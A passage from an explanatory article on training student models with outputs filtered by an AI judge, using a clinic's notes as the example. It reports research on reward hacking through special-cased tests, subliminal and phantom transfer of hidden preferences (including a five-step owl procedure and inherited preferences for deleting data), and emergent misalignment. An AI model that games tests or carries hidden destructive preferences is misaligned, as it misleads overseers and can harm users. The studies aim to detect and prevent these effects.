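$$E_k \le \rho^{2k} E_0 + d\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \cdots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $d$ is the number of values to estimate, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data and $n_j$ measures how much accepted data each round supplies. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second vanishes if the datasets keep growing. The estimate then converges to $\theta_c$, whatever the truth is. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

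Yi and colleagues also ran the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small generator on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the tenth of its outputs that a second network, the verifier, rated most realistic. With the strongest verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator's score on a standard measure of image quality levelled off at 21.2 (lower is better). A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. Much of the improvement therefore came from what the verifier had learned from images that the generator was never trained on. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

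A language model has no single correct $\theta$, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem can't predict where a clinic's loop would settle. Their one language experiment, on news summaries, didn't test a biased judge because it scored outputs against human-written references. But the rise and fall in the one-number example is a good reason to have clinicians grade a sample of notes after every round, since the judge's own scores wouldn't show when the notes had started to get worse. If the clinicians' corrections go back into the rubric, the evaluator is no longer fixed, and the loop can settle closer to what they want.

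## Whether a student can outperform its judge

If repeated training pulls a student towards its judge's preferences, whether the judge sets an upper limit on the student depends on what outperforming the judge means. The student might write better notes than the judge would, or be right more often than the judge's verdicts are. It could do either without the judge's scores showing it.

A student often produces better work than its judge can. A test suite can't write programs, and the box-checking program that selected images for Wang and colleagues can't draw. Among judges that can write, the best example is Gemini, which was both teacher and judge in Baseten's iterative SFT experiments. The Qwen student scored well above Gemini in Baseten's tests on emergency charts, although the comparison is with Gemini's first draft, not with what Gemini could write after a few rounds of revision.

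### Random errors and repeated errors

It is harder for a student to be right more often than its judge, because everything it learns about the task comes from outputs the judge accepted. Suppose 20% of the clinic's gold notes are wrong, all because they omit an allergy the patient mentioned in passing. If the judge overlooks such omissions at random, 80% of the gold notes for any kind of transcript still record the allergy. A student that reproduces these proportions omits the allergy 20% of the time. But if the clinic sets the student's temperature to zero, so that it always writes the most likely next token, it should record the allergy nearly every time and so be more accurate than the notes it learned from.

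Suppose instead that the judge never detects a missing allergy when the patient refers to the drug by its brand name, and that this accounts for the same 20% of notes. Every gold note for those transcripts omits the allergy, so the student learns to omit it too, and changing the temperature does not correct the omission.

In the table, 20% of the accepted notes are wrong in every row.

| Where the wrong notes come from | Student that matches the data | Student that gives its likeliest answer |
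|---|---|---|
| Random errors on every kind of transcript | 80% right | 100% right |
| One mistake in every accepted note, on a fifth of transcripts | 80% right | 80% right |
| One mistake in 60% of accepted notes, on a third of transcripts | 80% right | 67% right |

In the last row, choosing the likeliest answer makes the student worse, because it turns a frequent mistake into a certain one.

The judge's overall precision therefore doesn't settle the matter. What counts is how often the judge accepts each particular mistake. As before, let $p$ be the chance that a draft is correct and $t$ the chance that the judge accepts a correct draft. If mistake $j$ appears in a share $m_j$ of drafts and the judge accepts it with probability $f_j$, the correct answer is the most common accepted one when

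$$tp > f_j m_j \quad \text{for every mistake } j.$$

On the clinic's hard transcripts, $p$ was 0.02 and $t$ was 0.9, so the left side is 0.018. If the judge accepts every mistake 5% of the time, the correct answer still comes first unless a single mistake makes up more than 36% of all drafts, even though only 27% of the accepted notes are correct. But a mistake that the judge always accepts outranks the correct answer if it appears in more than 1.8% of drafts.

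This calculation treats the note as a single answer, so it overstates how well the method works. The clinic usually has one gold note per transcript, so the student can only average over transcripts that it treats as similar. A zero temperature also picks the most likely token at each step, which does not guarantee the most likely note. Averaging should work reasonably well for separate facts, such as an allergy or a dose, and less well for an assessment that two good doctors might write in completely different ways. Zhou and colleagues saw little sign of such averaging in programming, where the student's gain fell in proportion to the share of correct programs in its data.

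In reinforcement learning, random errors in the reward can also do less harm than repeated ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reached 72.0% on MATH500 after training with the reward reversed on 40% of its questions, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. In another experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", and success on the real task ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. But a Llama model's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, so random errors aren't always harmless.

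### Learning from weaker players

The best-known demonstration that a model can outperform its sources comes from chess. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, first prove that it can't happen if the model only matches its data. Suppose $k$ players contribute equally, and $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves. A model that reproduces the mixture of their moves has an average quality of

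$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member. A low temperature changes the result, since the model then plays the move that most of the players would choose. If their blunders differ, the vote removes most of them. The players don't even have to be different people. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature also works for data from a single expert who makes errors at random, which is the closest case to a judge with random errors.

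They then trained models with 50 million parameters on only the moves and results of games from Lichess, a public chess server. Each model was trained only on games between players up to a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than 1500.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The data fit this explanation, because the players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. The benefit was also concentrated in a few positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points across all positions, but by more than 5 in some.

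Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a much larger effect with invented facts. They simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the others. They then trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on text from 100 of these experts. The model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1.

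Abreu and colleagues point out that people often share misconceptions, which makes a majority vote unreliable. A model can still outperform its sources if each of them writes mostly about what they know, as lawyers comment on law more than on medicine. A judge could do something similar by giving no verdict when its confidence is low. The training data would then come mainly from transcripts on which the judge is reliable, but it would leave out many of the hard ones.

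Zhang and colleagues relate their result to "weak-to-strong generalization", Collin Burns and colleagues' 2023 term for cases where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. A strong student may already be able to recognize a good note, in which case the labels mostly show which task to perform. This would give the student another way to outperform a weak judge, without depending on a vote, but it seems less likely to help a small student of a large teacher. The vote recovers the best of what the sources often do, and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

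### What the judge's scores can show

If a student becomes more accurate than its judge, the judge's scores may not show it, because the judge marks the student down wherever the student is right and the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct notes, every note containing one particular mistake, and 5% of other wrong notes. It would score three students as follows.

| Student | Notes that are correct | Notes the judge accepts |
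|---|---|---|
| Makes scattered errors | 80% | 73% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes only the mistake the judge always accepts | 80% | 92% |

The judge correctly ranks the perfect student above the one with scattered errors, but it gives its highest score to the student that has learned the judge's blind spot. Training on notes the judge accepts tends to produce that student.

Evaluation is circular when the judge that filtered the training data also grades the result. A high score may mean that the student writes good notes or that it has learned what this judge rewards, and the score alone doesn't show which. Style may also inflate the score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) cites evidence that models favour their own writing and prefer long answers and lists regardless of quality. A student trained on Gemini's notes has learned to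 write like Gemini, so Gemini may grade it generously.

Error rates measured earlier may not apply either. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. They also note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while a student's outputs change during training.

### A limit on judging stronger models

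Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the judge scores a model by how often its answers match the judge's own. The judge is right on 80% of questions. Two models are right on all of those and on some others, for totals of 85% and 95%. The first disagrees with the judge on 5% of questions and the second on 15%, so the judge scores the first at 95% and the second, which is the better model, at 85%. The same reversal occurs for any set of models that are right wherever the judge is.

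Real models overlap less neatly. Dorner and colleagues graded the top ten models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using answers from Llama-3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. If it agrees with the correct verdict on a share $r$ of outputs, its average score can be too high or too low by up to $1-r$. Without further assumptions, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. For a judge with 85% agreement, that is 30 points. To separate models that are 2 points apart, agreement would have to exceed 99%. This is the worst case, in which all the judge's errors raise one model's score or lower the other's, but training a student to score well with the judge could plausibly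 come close to it.

The usual remedy is to have people grade a small sample and use it to correct the judge. Let $\tilde s$ be the judge's verdict on a note and $s$ the clinician's, each 0 or 1. With $N$ notes that only the judge has graded and $n$ that both have graded, the corrected estimate of the student's true score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right).$$

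The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are uninformative. Dorner and colleagues prove that this version is the best possible under their assumptions, and that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge it multiplies the value of the clinicians' grades by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the student is right. (The agreement must also be at least 50%.) In that case the judge can at most double the value of the human grades.

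This limit does not apply to the clinic's first example. The judge accepted 60% of the student's notes, a physician would have signed 53%, and the judge and physician agreed on 93%. The correlation is high enough to multiply the value of the physician's grades by about 4.2, so 200 graded notes would be worth as much as 840. But the judge becomes less useful for measuring the student as the student improves. If a physician would sign 95% of the student's notes and the judge still agreed with the physician on 93%, 200 graded notes would be worth at most 400.

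In tests on MMLU and on a set of chatbot comparisons, the gain nearly always stayed below two, and often well below, even for some models weaker than the judge. The clear exception was when a leading model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of giving a plain verdict helped somewhat. The limit also doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task, as may be the case for spotting a missing allergy.

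### Independent graders

The easiest way to test for circular evaluation is to add a second judge from another model family that played no part in the training. If the student leads its teacher by 20 points according to the training judge but by only 5 according to the second, much of its lead probably comes from fitting the training judge's preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of such judges. An independent panel can still share the training judge's mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did, and a panel that grades against the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. Only people who read the notes without the rubric can test for those omissions, and the clinic needs their grades for the correction anyway.

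Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a judge. At regular points in training, they put the rubric in the model's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then removed the rubric and measured how much less probable the same answers became. A small drop means that the model already writes as if the rubric were in its prompt.

In each of their four training runs, this measure followed the panel's scores closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. With a weak judge, both peaks came in the middle of training, while the judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. A clinic could use the measure to decide when to stop training. But it tracks only how well the student has learned the rubric, so it would miss the same omissions.

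### Traits that pass the filter

Even a judge that makes no errors checks only some properties of the teacher's writing. The training data also contains the unchecked properties, and some of them can change how the student behaves.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) tested this with programming problems. Each prompt included some tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. Such special-casing is a form of *reward hacking*, scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and 28% of its solutions did so. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only those the judge considered honest, and checked these by hand, which caught two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final set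 had 146 examples.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest solutions in two ways. With the original system prompt left in the training examples, the model hacked less often on new problems. With the prompt removed, it hacked more often than before training, even though the training data contained no hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each solution. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. The model learned to think about the tests without being asked to, which sometimes led it to hack on new problems. Other models also hacked more when trained on the same examples with the prompt removed than with it kept. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini hacked a lot before training, and both kinds of training reduced their hacking, but training with the prompt removed reduced it less.

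The experiment is small and covers one type of task. It also doesn't test training on the solutions without the reasoning, which would be the most useful comparison for the clinic. Several readers of the original post predicted that the effect would mostly disappear in that case. If so, a student that trains only on finished notes is fairly safe from the effect. But removing a prompt before training is also how deliberative alignment teaches a model to follow a safety policy, and how the clinic might teach its student the ten criteria. The technique teaches whatever the prompt encourages. If a search prompt tells the teacher to satisfy the grader, the student could therefore learn to pursue that goal too, even if every note the teacher produces is good.

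*Subliminal learning* is a stranger case, because the data appear to have nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, explain the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher in its system prompt that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
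4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl. No rubric for number lists could have caught this, since each list is a perfectly good answer.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the teacher and student have to share a base model, so that both start from the same trained parameters. Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and that training on those numbers then makes "owl" more likely. This effect would depend on quirks of one set of parameters. Later experiments have found some transfer between different base models, but Feng and colleagues describe it as weak.

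Follow-up work found that the effect depends heavily on the details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. One Qwen student, trained on lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves, named the wolf 50% of the time with the prompt used in training and 13% of the time with an empty one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, got a meaningful effect from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and couldn't transfer the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans.

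Nief and colleagues also concluded that the effect is a by-product of training small adapters, because it was strongest at medium adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues dispute this. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every size, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset 40 times didn't have the same effect as adding new lists.

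Number-list effects are probably not a concern for a clinic that trains a Qwen student on Gemini's notes, because this setup doesn't meet the shared-model condition. A developer who trains a model on its own accepted outputs does meet it. Small adapters are a popular way to save money.

Ordinary text can also carry a trait between model families. In *phantom transfer*, which Andrew Draganov and colleagues introduced in 2026, a teacher with a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday requests. A judge told about the preference removes every answer that seems to show it, but students from other families trained on the remaining answers still pick it up. This looks less mysterious than subliminal learning because later work found faint traces of the preference in the text. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that simple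 text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) can reveal the preference's topic. A judge that checks one answer at a time may miss a slight bias that is clear across thousands of answers.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested a more worrying trait, a preference for destructive actions such as deleting data. After a keyword filter had run, a language-model auditor found only one more record to remove out of 1,200. The auditor didn't reduce the average rate at which students showed the preference, which was 41.8% with it and 35.5% without. The results were very noisy, since removing that one record took one student from 8.8% to 27.8%. When the teacher was destructive only after a trigger phrase, its students didn't inherit the preference, possibly because that teacher had learned it less thoroughly.

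Outputs that do exploit the evaluator may cause wider harm if they get through. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a model that had learned to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated areas, which is called *emergent misalignment*. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies the same effect after reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with wrong tests, where a model could succeed by quitting before the tests ran. The researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented such tricks as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would stop the model from generalising from the tricks to other bad behaviour, but it still became misaligned.

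Feng and colleagues found that the same data had almost no effect under one training setup and a strong effect under another, so the clinic can't determine what a student will learn by inspecting the gold outputs alone. It would also have to test the trained student, including on requests unrelated to clinical notes.
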